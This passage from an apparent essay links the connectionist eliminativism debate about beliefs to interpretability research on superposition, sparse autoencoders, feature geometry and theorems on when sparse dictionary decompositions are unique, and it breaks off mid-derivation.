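This answers a stronger claim than the argument needs, though. Ramsey and colleagues can agree that the stored information has effects while denying that some of it can have effects when the rest does not. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, state the idea better. They read it as the claim that if the nodes and connections that encode one representation are active, then every representation encoded by the same nodes and connections is active too. As a counterexample they offer a network that Egan describes as very simple, in which a single representation can be added or deleted although it is realized in a distributed way. Adding and deleting is Henry's case, but a counterexample to the causal claim needs two representations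 that share the same weights, where one has an effect and the other does not.

Egan also has a positive view, minimalism, on which beliefs in folk psychology are internal causes of behaviour, with no claim about how they are realized. Children can explain people's behaviour by their beliefs at about six, and there is no evidence that they have any opinion on cognitive architecture. On Egan's view, it would take something bizarre to show that folk psychology is false, such as the discovery that most apparent humans are robots remotely controlled by Martians. Radu Bogdan goes further and denies that folk psychology is a theory of the mind's inner workings. He regards it as a practice of using and sharing information about other people. If he is right, the 1990 argument fails at the outset, but the opposing view, that science will find real internal states corresponding to our beliefs, also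 loses its support.

Minimalism is persuasive as an account of what ordinary people assume. Still, a child who says that Clouseau worked it out from the train is committed to some difference between that case and one where he worked it out from the hotel. Egan suggests that the current pattern of hidden activation may explain which beliefs are at work in a given episode. If so, the difference could lie in that pattern, and we would have to measure the activations to find out whether it does.

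In *Radical Ascent* (1991), the philosopher Andy Clark tries to answer the Clouseau question without examining a system's internal workings. He defends a position he calls "dog-legged realism". A system must first qualify as a believer by grasping the relevant concepts and having a conscious mental life. A belief then counts as a cause of an action if the agent wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 wouldn't have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur.

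In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich answers that this test goes wrong when either of two beliefs would have been enough. Suppose Clouseau reasoned from his belief that the train was out of service. Without that belief, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. The test therefore gives the wrong result, since the train belief did cause his inference. Stich notes that such cases are common. The natural repair is to ask whether Clouseau actually retrieved the hotel belief from memory on this occasion, but that brings back a distinguishable internal event, which Clark wanted to do without. Clark's test also presupposes that we know what the network would be like without the belief. That is easy to say for "Fish have eggs" in Network A, but many different networks lack "Dogs have fur", and they needn't agree about anything else.

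In *Beyond Eliminativism*, Clark gives a better reply to the charge that believers are too varied to form a single category. He argues that a good high-level description can group physically different mechanisms, and that folk psychology may do this even if its terms don't pick out discrete states. For example, corkscrews can use levers, wings or gas cartridges, but "corkscrew" is still a good category.

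Both sides used an example from Paul Smolensky, whose account of connectionism Ramsey and colleagues rely on. In his networks, the patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar are all different and have only a family resemblance. Stich had already argued in *From connectionism to eliminativism* that eliminativism would plausibly follow if models like Smolensky's succeeded across a broad range of psychology. According to Egan, Martin Davies drew a similar conclusion in 1991 because he held that having a concept requires one common state that operates whenever the thinker uses it. But different vectors can share a component, as $c + a$ and $c + b$ share $c$. The differences between the coffee patterns therefore don't rule out a common part, which a dictionary might list as a latent.

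Stich came to doubt the last step of the 1990 argument, which goes from folk psychology being wrong about how beliefs work to there being no beliefs. Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, but planets exist. To conclude that beliefs don't exist, one also needs a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. If a few false claims are enough to leave a word referring to nothing, then hardly anything exists, because every theory contains some false claims. If almost no amount of error is enough, then phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. In 1990 the three philosophers had hoped for a theory somewhere in between. In *Do True Believers Exist?* Stich says there is no correct theory for such cases, and that eliminativism is probably neither true nor false. His doubts don't affect the argument's claim about networks, which researchers can check.

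### Van Gelder's stronger sense of superposition

The word "superposition" has changed its meaning, so superposition in language models doesn't confirm the 1990 argument. In his dissertation *Distributed Representation* (1989), the philosopher Tim van Gelder defined distribution by superposition, meaning that a scheme represents several contents over the same space, so that a single point represents many contents at once. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains why he wanted such a strong definition. Using many units for each item isn't enough, since a mental image may be spread over a large area of the brain without counting as distributed in the connectionist sense. The items have to share the same resources, as the sixteen propositions do in the weights of Network A.

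Interpretability researchers usually use "superposition" to mean only that there are more features than dimensions, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does. Van Gelder's definition has no numerical condition, so two contents sharing a thousand units would qualify. It also doesn't include addition, although *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites him for the idea that networks combine features by adding them. For example, the vector for an image of an elephant and a pink ball would be roughly the sum of the vectors for the elephant and the ball.

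Van Gelder's sense is the stronger one when it comes to separability. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ have directions $w_a$ and $w_b$ of length 1 that are nearly at right angles. To remove $a$ from an activation vector $x$, subtract the part of $x$ that lies along $w_a$:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot w_a)\, w_a$$

The readout for $b$ then becomes

$$x' \cdot w_b = x \cdot w_b - (x \cdot w_a)(w_a \cdot w_b)$$

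If $a$ has the value 1 and the overlap $w_a \cdot w_b$ is 0.05, removing $a$ changes the readout for $b$ by only 0.05. So $a$ is almost a separate item, although both features are spread over the same neurons. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, the overlap is −0.5, and removing $a$ changes the readout for $b$ by 0.5. Under van Gelder's full sense of superposition, the same resources represent $a$ and $b$, and there is no vector like $w_a$ that belongs to $a$ alone and could be subtracted.

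The 1990 argument depends on superposition in van Gelder's sense. A model that represents a million features along nearly orthogonal directions has, if anything, the kind of hidden discrete code that Ramsey and colleagues admitted would weaken their argument.

Whether two representations are superposed depends on what counts as a resource, which LibreTexts lists among the difficulties with van Gelder's definition. The two features rotated by 45 degrees in the earlier example share all their resources if we count neurons and none if we count directions. *Distributed vs. local representation* suggests that defining distribution by matching items to resources "may be misguided" altogether. Van Gelder also allowed degrees of superposition, as does the calculation above, where the size of the overlap can range from 0 to 1.

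### Looking for the hidden code

In 1990 nobody had a systematic method of looking for a covert discrete code, so it was reasonable to leave the burden of proof with the critic. Dictionary learning is such a method, and a latent like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge is already more than the "mere logical possibility" that Ramsey and colleagues dismissed.

Finding a dictionary doesn't settle the matter, because some dictionary is always available. For Network A, we can list sixteen directions, one for the hidden pattern that each proposition produces, so that every pattern is an exact multiple of a single entry. This looks like one vehicle per proposition, but it shows only that the sixteen inputs produced sixteen patterns. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) makes the general point that loose rules for mapping an algorithm onto a system may allow too many claims about what the system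 represents. The word processor example suggests a stricter test. Someone who understands the code should be able to erase one item without changing the others, and the item should have effects of its own.

Most of the memorable latents stand for things or properties rather than beliefs. Active latents for fish and eggs wouldn't distinguish the belief that fish have eggs from the belief that they don't, or from merely wondering whether they do.

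Even a latent for the whole proposition would be a state of the activations, so the reply about kangaroos still applies. A dictionary of activations therefore can't answer Henry's case, in which he loses a standing belief about the keys. It could still answer Clouseau's, where the question is which belief was at work on one occasion, because one would look for that belief in the activations at the time.

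## How many features fit in an activation space

When two feature directions overlap by only 0.05, an analyst can remove one and leave the other almost intact. A layer with many such directions would hold many nearly separate states. The number of states depends steeply on how much overlap counts as negligible, which supports an argument that networks have no definite number of states, and so no definite number of beliefs.

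### Packing directions

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has 4,096 dimensions in each layer, so at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another. Fitting more requires some overlap, meaning that the dot product of any two directions, each of length 1, can lie anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

Random directions already come close to being perpendicular. Their dot product is a sum of 4,096 small terms, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Here that is 1/64, or about 0.016, and much larger values are very rare:

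$$P(|u \cdot v| > \varepsilon) \le 2\,e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

A set of $N$ random directions contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. Multiplying this by the probability above gives the expected number of pairs with too much overlap, and the product is less than $N^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. If $N$ is $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$, the expected number is less than one, so some draws contain no such pair and at least $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions fit.

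At a tolerance of 0.1 the exponent is 10.24, which gives about 28,000 directions. They form 392 million pairs, each with at most a 2.6 in a billion chance of overlapping by more than the tolerance. Doubling the tolerance to 0.2 quadruples the exponent and raises the number of directions to about $6 \times 10^{17}$.

This formula gives only a minimum. At a tolerance of 0.05 it guarantees just 12 directions, although 4,096 perpendicular ones fit anyway. For very small tolerances a limit from above is more useful. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the Welch–Rankin bound, according to which any $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions include a pair that overlaps by at least

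$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

Solving for $n$ at a tolerance of 0.01 gives at most about 6,900 directions. Above a tolerance of 1/64 the bound sets no limit.

| Tolerance | Directions that fit in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 4,096 |
| 0.01 | at most about 6,900 |
| 0.1 | at least about 28,000 |
| 0.2 | at least about $6 \times 10^{17}$ |

### Reading a feature while others are active

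A direction is useful only if the network can read it while other features are active. Suppose that 100 other features are active at strength 1, all in random directions. Each adds a false signal of typical size 1/64 to the readout. The signals are as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.16$$

Whether that matters depends on the readout. A simple readout might treat a feature as active if its value exceeds one half. An inactive feature crosses this threshold only if the interference exceeds 3.2 standard deviations, which happens about 7 times in 10,000. With 28,000 features, this produces about 19 false alarms per input. With a million, it produces nearly 700, far more than the 100 features that are active. If only 10 features are active, the standard deviation falls to 0.05 and false alarms practically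 never happen.

More generally, when $k$ features are active, an inactive one crosses the threshold with a probability of at most about $e^{-d/(8k)}$. With $n$ features in total, the expected number of false alarms stays below one if $k$ is below $d/(8 \ln n)$. In 4,096 dimensions, that allows 37 active features out of a million, 24 out of a billion and 12 out of $6 \times 10^{17}$. A layer can therefore hold vastly more features with little added interference, provided that few of them are active together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a result of the same order, $d/\log n$, for on-or-off features that become active at random.

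Some combinations of active features interfere more than a random combination would, because their overlaps with a given readout all have the same sign. At a tolerance of 0.1, five active features can then produce a false signal of 0.5, and at 0.2, three can produce 0.6. Guarantees that cover every combination therefore allow fewer active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues put the number on the order of $\sqrt{d/\log n}$ for random directions and $\sqrt{d}$ for the most evenly spread ones.

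The number of features that fit also depends on how accurately they must be read out. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) distinguish three standards in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. The strictest requires the readout to come within a fixed error of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every input. A looser one applies a ReLU and requires accuracy only on average. The loosest requires only that some threshold separate the inputs with the feature from those without it, however thin the margin.

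Hänni and colleagues argue that a network may be unable to combine features that meet only the loosest standard. In their example, activations are spread over a square, and the two features are "first coordinate positive" and "second coordinate positive". They claim that no further layer can make "both positive" readable by a threshold. This seems to be wrong, because three ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of the two coordinates, which is positive exactly when both are. The practical worry is still sound, since even slight interference can eliminate a small margin.

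### Computing takes more neurons than storing

A feature has effects only if later parts of the network read its direction and combine it with others. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study how many neurons a network needs to do this when both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition. In one of their problems, the network has to compute $m'$ outputs, each the AND of two input features (on only when both are on).

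A lower limit on the number of weights comes from counting the possible tasks. The simplest task is to put features in a prescribed order. A million features have $1{,}000{,}000!$ possible orders, and a network whose weights can be set to produce any of them needs about 18.5 million bits to distinguish them all. At 8 bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, or a square weight matrix about 1,500 neurons across. This argument makes no assumption about geometry or the type of neuron.

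Adler and Shavit prove that a network computing $m'$ pairwise ANDs needs at least on the order of $m' \log m'$ parameters and $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons, assuming a fixed number of bits per parameter. So $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. Their explicit construction uses on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons, so the limit is nearly tight. Storing $m'$ features can take as few as $\log m'$ neurons, up to a constant. Going from a million features to a trillion doubles the dimensions needed for storage but multiplies the neurons needed for computing by more than a thousand. Ignoring constant factors, the limit for 4,096 neurons is about two million computed features, but the same neurons can store $6 \times 10^{17}$ features at a tolerance of 0.2.

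Hänni and colleagues show how a network can compute in superposition. One neuron can compute "A and B" by adding the two inputs, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU, but covering every pair among 1,000 inputs this way takes 499,500 neurons. Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, also with a bias of −1, so that it responds only when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read off "A and B", they average the outputs of all neurons connected to both inputs.

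Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each has a one-in-ten chance of connecting to any given input. About 100 neurons then connect to both input A and input B. If A and B are both on, all 100 output at least 1, so their average output is at least 1. If A and some third input are on but B is off, only about ten of the 100 respond, and the average is 0.1. If two unrelated inputs are on, about one responds, and the average is 0.01. So 10,000 neurons can approximately compute what would otherwise take 499,500, as long as few inputs are on at once.

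When the inputs are also in superposition, a single layer needs about $\sqrt{m}$ neurons for $m$ inputs, leaving out logarithmic factors. Deep networks need about $m^{2/3}$, because errors build up and extra layers have to remove them. (The paper's abstract gives the larger figure for a single layer too.)

Getting a huge number of ANDs from relatively few neurons doesn't violate Adler and Shavit's limit. The limit applies to networks whose weights select one list of ANDs from many possible lists and pass exactly those on to the next layer. Hänni and colleagues' layer always makes the same complete list available, and the person reading it supplies the information about which AND is which. They also prove that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable. They conclude that someone can read a concept from a network that doesn't use it, and that many SAE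 latents may also be readable without the network using them.

Discrete tokening requires a belief to have effects, so the relevant limit is on how many features a layer can compute with, which rules out the largest numbers in the table. Hänni and colleagues estimate that a layer can store and compute with about $d^2$ features, or about 17 million for Llama 3.1 8B. This estimate could be wrong, because the theorems cover only yes-or-no features with few active at a time. Adler and Shavit also assume a fixed output order for their sharpest limits, and can prove only weaker ones without it.

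### Does anything fix the tolerance?

The argument that the number of beliefs is indeterminate assumes that each belief needs its own vehicle, and that two directions count as separate vehicles only if they overlap by less than the tolerance. A layer then has room for at most 6,900 vehicles at one tolerance and more than $10^{17}$ at another. Nothing in the weights or activations is labelled as the tolerance, so on this argument there is no fact about how many states or beliefs the network has.

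This argument confuses the number of features an activation space can hold with the number a network actually represents in it. The tolerance affects how many can fit, but to show that it also affects how many there are, the argument needs the further premise that the tolerance affects which of the directions the network uses count as separate.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) give some evidence for that premise in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They built 32 directions in Llama models from pairs of opposites such as beautiful and ugly or soft and hard. If these directions were perpendicular, any three components would account for about 9 percent of the variance among them. The first three accounted for more than 45 percent in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 33 percent in one with 70 billion. When they pushed a word's activation along one direction,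 the model's ratings of the word on the other scales also changed, roughly in proportion to how much the directions overlapped. Many of the 32 would not count as separate features under a strict tolerance for overlap, but more of them would under a looser one, even in the same network.

One could reply that the network itself determines the tolerance. Small networks trained on sparse artificial features learn slightly negative biases, which act as thresholds that remove weak interference. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 Small in which small changes to an activation vector barely altered the output, and they take this as weak evidence of error correction. If interference below some level has no effect on later layers, researchers can measure that level instead of choosing it.

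This reply partly succeeds, because it limits the count to features with effects and so excludes the ANDs in a random layer, which nothing uses. But a network has many thresholds, and the interference at each one varies with the number of features active on a given input. Two neurons may tolerate different amounts of overlap between the same two features. Kozlowski and Boutyline's results also suggest that some interference gets past the thresholds, with effects that grow steadily as the overlap grows. We can therefore measure how separate two features are by how the network uses them, but this doesn't give us a cutoff for counting them as distinct.

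Another reply is that the number of features is vague in the ordinary way that the number of hills is. Whether two summits count as one hill or two depends on how deep the dip between them must be, so there is no exact number of hills. Hills still exist, though, and a lone hill on a plain is clearly a single hill. Similarly, a feature that barely overlaps with any other would count as separate at any sensible tolerance.

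This seems right as an answer to the argument about the total. Theories of belief never needed a total, since a person can derive endless beliefs from explicit ones. But vagueness is harmless only in clear cases, and directions for evaluative properties such as "good" and "beautiful" may often be borderline. Kozlowski and Boutyline raise the possibility that "true–false", "good–bad" and "safe–dangerous" share a low-dimensional space. If so, a state proposed as a model's judgement that a sentence is true may be hard to separate from its judgement that the sentence describes something good. Such cases are a problem for the view that a separable state either exists or doesn't, but not for the view that separability comes in degrees.

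Even a fixed tolerance would not determine which directions are on the list, because rotating a whole set of directions leaves every overlap unchanged. Whether the data determine a unique set is a separate question.

### Circles and curves

Some features seem to occupy several dimensions, so it is unclear what to count. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a feature as reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location feature. A feature with a separate direction for every breed of dog splits into parts that are never active together, since no more than one breed is present at a time. A feature that doesn't split is irreducible. Real data never fit this definition exactly, so Engels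 and colleagues score features by degree and concede that the degree may be subjective.

They searched for irreducible features by grouping similar SAE latents and plotting the activations that each group reconstructs. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations from one group formed a circle with the days of the week in calendar order, and those from another group did the same for the months.

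To find out whether models use the circle, they gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In the early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the layer's whole activation vector. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

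If the seven days of the week are represented as equally spaced directions in a plane, the number of features depends on the readout. Neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart, so the readout for Monday gives 1 on Monday and 0.62 on Tuesday and Sunday. That overlap exceeds a tolerance of 0.2, so neighbouring days do not count as separate directions. No linear readout for a single day can bring its outputs on all seven days within 0.4 of the correct 0 or 1, so by the strictest standard the plane contains no day-of-the-week features. Applying a threshold of 0.8 to each readout identifies every day perfectly, which gives seven features. If any property that a straight line can separate counts as a feature, there are 42, one for every run of one to six consecutive days, such as the weekend.

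Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a reason for treating such a group differently from other overlapping features. Two unrelated topics may share dimensions only because they rarely occur together, and an analyst would want to separate them. But the days of the week may share a plane because their order matters, so separating them loses information. In one example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails lie at opposite ends of a line perpendicular to it. These five directions form two groups, which together take up three dimensions. Engels and colleagues similarly apply the tolerance only between groups.

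Is the weekday circle one vehicle or seven? Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it is a continuous ring. The phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. They averaged the activations for each day and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they moved an activation around the curve in equal steps at an early layer and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. Steps near a weekday had little effect, while steps between weekdays had a large one.

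They also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days:

- Clock times moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much.
- Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between "early" and "late", changed it by one to two hours.
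- Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" gave activations close to one of the two days, not between them. As the prompt became more evenly balanced, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle.
- In ordinary web text, the seven days looked badly smeared at first. After the researchers subtracted the shift that the preceding words cause in all seven days alike, seven distinct clusters remained.

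The clock and train results count strongly against reading the circle as a continuous measure of time. The evidence from sensitivity is weaker. Gupta and colleagues found that changes in the model's scores for the weekday names account for much but not all of the pattern. They also say researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks the states a model normally uses.

The best description may be one vehicle with seven states. If there were seven vehicles that could be active independently, a prompt that mentions two days equally often should produce roughly the sum of their directions, which for neighbouring days points halfway between them. Gupta and colleagues' balanced prompts did not produce this. Someone who individuates vehicles by their effects could still count seven, since each state has its own effects. On either count, the plane seems to hold only one day at a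 time.

Properties that vary continuously are harder cases. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that when researchers moved activations between typical points on such curves, the model's colour names and descriptions of temperature changed smoothly. Smooth outputs can mislead, since Gupta and colleagues found that even the weekday circle produces them when the intervention is close to the output. But colours and temperatures, unlike weekdays, have intermediate values, so there is more reason to expect a real curve.

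Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, studied a curve for release dates in Llama 2 7B, using songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. His method finds functions of the date that a linear readout can predict from the activations, and together they trace out the curve. Any rotation of the top five functions describes the same curve equally well, and he chose one that makes each function close to zero over most of the range. The rotated functions approximately separate the seven decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. An analyst could therefore count one curve, five functions or seven decades in the same activations. Moving an activation along the curve changed the release year that the model gave, so later layers use the curve, but this result is consistent with all three counts.

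## Theorems on when a sparse decomposition is unique

The overlaps between directions do not determine which directions are on a network's list, but the activation vectors might. Researchers in signal processing have studied a general form of this problem since the 2000s. Every vector in a dataset is a sum of a few entries from an unknown list, and the task is to recover the list from the vectors alone. If only one list fits, it is identifiable. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) calls it "vacuous" to claim that an SAE can learn the true features without first settling whether the data identify them.

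### Too many ways to write a vector

When there are more directions than dimensions, some combination of the directions, with weights that are not all zero, adds up to zero. Adding any nonzero multiple of that combination to one description of a vector gives another description of the same vector, so the vector has infinitely many descriptions.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with three directions at 120 degrees for red, green and blue. One unit of each adds up to zero. Dark red, with strengths (1/3, 0, 0), therefore has the same vector as a salmon colour with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), which is dark red plus two thirds of a unit of each colour. If at most two colours may be active, dark red is the only possible decomposition of that vector. But the plane can then no longer represent salmon or white, which need all three colours.

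This works only because strengths can't be negative. Otherwise dark red would also be −1/3 green and −1/3 blue, which has only two active colours. Uniqueness with strengths of either sign takes more dimensions. Suppose that two different descriptions, each with at most $k$ active entries, give the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. So the description is unique if every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent. This is the spark condition. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $A$, it reads

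$$A a_1 = A a_2 \ \Rightarrow\ a_1 = a_2 \qquad \text{whenever } a_1 \text{ and } a_2 \text{ have at most } k \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

This condition requires at least $2k$ dimensions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every matrix with that many rows satisfies it, but checking a particular matrix is computationally intractable in general.

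The restricted isometry condition adds a safety margin. The half of it that matters here requires, for some fixed $\gamma$ above zero,

$$\lVert A v \rVert \ \ge\ \gamma \lVert v \rVert \qquad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

This means that no combination of $2k$ or fewer directions may come close to cancelling out. (The full condition also sets an upper limit on the length of $Av$.) The margin limits the effect of noise in the activations. If two descriptions with at most $k$ active entries give vectors a distance $\varepsilon$ apart, their strengths differ by at most $\varepsilon/\gamma$.

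If $v$ has nonzero entries for at most ten of the 28,000 directions that fit in 4,096 dimensions at a tolerance of 0.1, the squared length of $Av$ is at least 1 − 9 × 0.1 = 0.1 times the squared length of $v$, so $\gamma$ is at least $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$. Every state with up to five active features therefore has only one description with five or fewer nonzero entries.

### When the list is unknown too

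An interpretability researcher has to find the list of directions as well as their strengths. Reordering the list always gives the same sum, and so does doubling a direction's length and halving its strength. Neither change affects the number of vehicles, so "unique" below means unique apart from order and scale.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved the classical uniqueness result in 2006. They assumed that the true list satisfies the spark condition, that every vector has exactly $k$ active entries, and that each possible combination of $k$ entries occurs at least $k+1$ times with sufficiently varied strengths. They also imposed similar conditions on any rival list. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) dropped the conditions on the rival list, requiring only that it have the same number of entries and use at most $k$ at a time.

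The geometry is easiest to see when two features are active at a time. States in which only features 1 and 2 are active all lie in one plane. If there are enough of these states, scattered over the plane, a rival dictionary that describes each state with two entries must have two entries that span the plane. The same is true of the plane of features 1 and 3. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of feature 1, so the rival dictionary must contain that direction.

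Hillar and Sommer show that when strengths are drawn at random, $k+1$ examples of every combination of $k$ active features are sufficient. That is 45 examples for six features with two active, but about $9 \times 10^{20}$ for 28,000 features with five active. This many may not be necessary, and they cite computer experiments in which far fewer seem to be enough.

Garfinkle and Hillar show that the decomposition can be unique even if many of the combinations never occur. Roughly, it is enough that every feature appears in the same number of combinations and that, for each feature, no other feature appears in all the same combinations. They also show that the result holds when there is noise, with errors in the recovered directions that grow in proportion to the noise.

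### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, apply this mathematics to language models. They start from a postulate, which is that the activation vector for an input $x$ is exactly

$$f(x) = A z(x).$$

The columns of $A$ are $M$ directions of length 1, which they call atoms. The list $z(x)$ contains the atoms' strengths, none of which is negative and at most $K$ of which are above zero. $A$ satisfies the restricted isometry inequality for combinations of $2K$ atoms. They call $M$ the dictionary's size and $K$ its description length.

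The theorems also require rich inputs. For any $K$ atoms, the inputs that activate only those atoms give a set of strengths, which are points in a $K$-dimensional space. The inputs are rich if, for every choice of $K$ atoms, no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the points. For $K = 2$, this means that the points must not all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin. So every combination of $K$ atoms has to occur, and the strengths within it have to vary independently.

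Theorem 1 concerns rival dictionaries that also reproduce $f(x)$ exactly for every input and satisfy the restricted isometry inequality for their own description length. If the inputs are rich:

- A rival with $M$ entries and description length $K$ is the atomic dictionary in a different order.
- No rival of any size has a description length below $K$.
- A rival with fewer than $M$ entries must use at least $2K$ of them on some input.

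The first two follow from the argument about planes. For the third, Peng and colleagues show that if the rival never uses $2K$ entries, each atom can be paired with a different entry of the rival, so the rival must have at least $M$ entries. They proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, used AI to prove the final versions, and have published proofs checked with Lean, a proof-verification program.

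The theorem does not cover rival dictionaries of the same size that use slightly more entries at a time, and such rivals exist. Suppose two of the entries are "cat" and "asleep", and a rival replaces the direction for "cat" with the direction for "cat" minus 0.2 times the direction for "asleep". Representing a text about a wide-awake cat now takes the new entry plus 0.2 times the "asleep" entry, so "asleep" is active in the rival but not in the original. The rival still has $M$ entries, is exact, and never uses more than $K+1$ of them at a time. Peng and colleagues' argument gives no reason to reject it except that it is less economical.

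### Colours and shapes

The example of coloured shapes from Leask and colleagues seems to contradict Theorem 1. The network has six features, so $M = 6$, and every input has one colour and one shape, so $K = 2$. Suppose the six feature directions are perpendicular, so that there is no interference. A blue square has the vector blue + square, which the nine-latent dictionary represents with the single latent (blue + square)/√2 at strength √2. This representation has a description length of 1, which Theorem 1 rules out.

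The theorem doesn't apply because the inputs aren't rich. No input is both red and blue, so that combination of two atoms never occurs. If blue and square are always at strength 1, every blue square is the same point, so they all lie on a single line.

Uniqueness fails because the strengths are fixed. Adding red-and-blue inputs while keeping the strengths fixed would not restore it, because a larger dictionary could have one latent for each of the 15 possible pairs. If the strengths vary independently, the nine-latent dictionary fails. For example, it cannot represent a pale blue square, with blue at 0.5 and square at 1, because each latent contributes colour and shape in equal amounts and no combination of them can give twice as much shape as colour. With independently varying strengths, Garfinkle and Hillar's conditions hold even though two colours never occur together, since blue circles,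 blue squares and blue triangles have only blue in common. With enough data, only one dictionary of six entries describes every input using two of them.

Limiting the list to six entries would not have helped while the strengths were fixed. Pick any vector $v$, add it to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions. Every input contains one colour and one shape, so $v$ always cancels:

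$$(\text{blue} + v) + (\text{square} - v) = \text{blue} + \text{square}.$$

After rescaling, this is a different list of six entries that is exact on every input and has the same entries active. There are infinitely many such lists, one for each choice of $v$.

Spare entries weaken the result even when strengths vary. By Garfinkle and Hillar's formula, each entry beyond six removes two features from the guarantee in this example, so with nine entries no features are guaranteed. Some of this loss reflects a real failure of uniqueness. With eight entries, we could replace "blue" with "blue minus a little circle", "blue minus a little square" and "blue minus a little triangle". Each new entry is active on only one kind of blue shape, and two entries still describe every input. This is feature splitting with no reconstruction error. Peng and colleagues' definition excludes it, because the new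 entries for circle and square are linearly dependent when taken together with "circle" and "square".

### The recovery principle

Theorem 1 is about exact dictionaries of the right size, and nobody has one. Theorem 2, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the share of training inputs on which atom $i$ is active. Rank the atoms from most to least common, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of $p_i$ over all the atoms after the first $m$. This is the average number of active atoms per input that a dictionary containing only the $m$ most common atoms would miss. A dictionary of size $m$ that comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible reconstruction error recovers every atom for which

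$$p_i \ \ge\ C\, T(m).$$

The dictionary then has a latent whose direction is close to the atom's and which, above some threshold, is active on nearly the same inputs. The constant $C$ depends on how close the match has to be, but not on $m$ or $M$. Larger dictionaries miss less, so they recover a growing number of the most common atoms, and the atoms they share with smaller dictionaries should stay. (Peng and colleagues have tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors.)

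The theorem assumes that every input activates exactly $K$ atoms, that their strengths vary over their whole range, and that whenever one atom is active, any other is inactive with at least some fixed probability. The last assumption excludes atoms that always occur together. If every training text that mentioned a tree also mentioned a sidewalk, nothing in the data would separate the two directions.

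The number of atoms the principle guarantees depends on how steeply frequency falls from the most common atom to the rarest. If the $i$-th most common atom is active with frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, $T(m)$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, and quadrupling the dictionary doubles the number of atoms guaranteed. If frequency falls only as $1/i$, as word frequencies roughly do, $T(m)$ stays large until the dictionary holds nearly every atom.

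Peng and colleagues don't give a value for $C$, but their proof implies that it is more than $10^{3000}$ when $K = 32$, the smallest number of active latents in their own SAEs. Since no atom is active on more than 100 percent of inputs, the proof then guarantees nothing unless the omitted atoms are practically never active. They say that the bound isn't tight, and in their simulations SAEs recover far more than the theorem guarantees. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect common features to be stable, while the evidence for language models comes from experiments.

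### Parents and children

Some features never occur without a broader one. A text about jazz is always about music, so "music" is a parent feature and "jazz" its child. Their strengths can be divided between two directions in more than one way. For any $\mu \ge 0$,

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c \ =\ (z_p + \mu z_c)\, a_p \ +\ z_c\,(a_c - \mu a_p),$$

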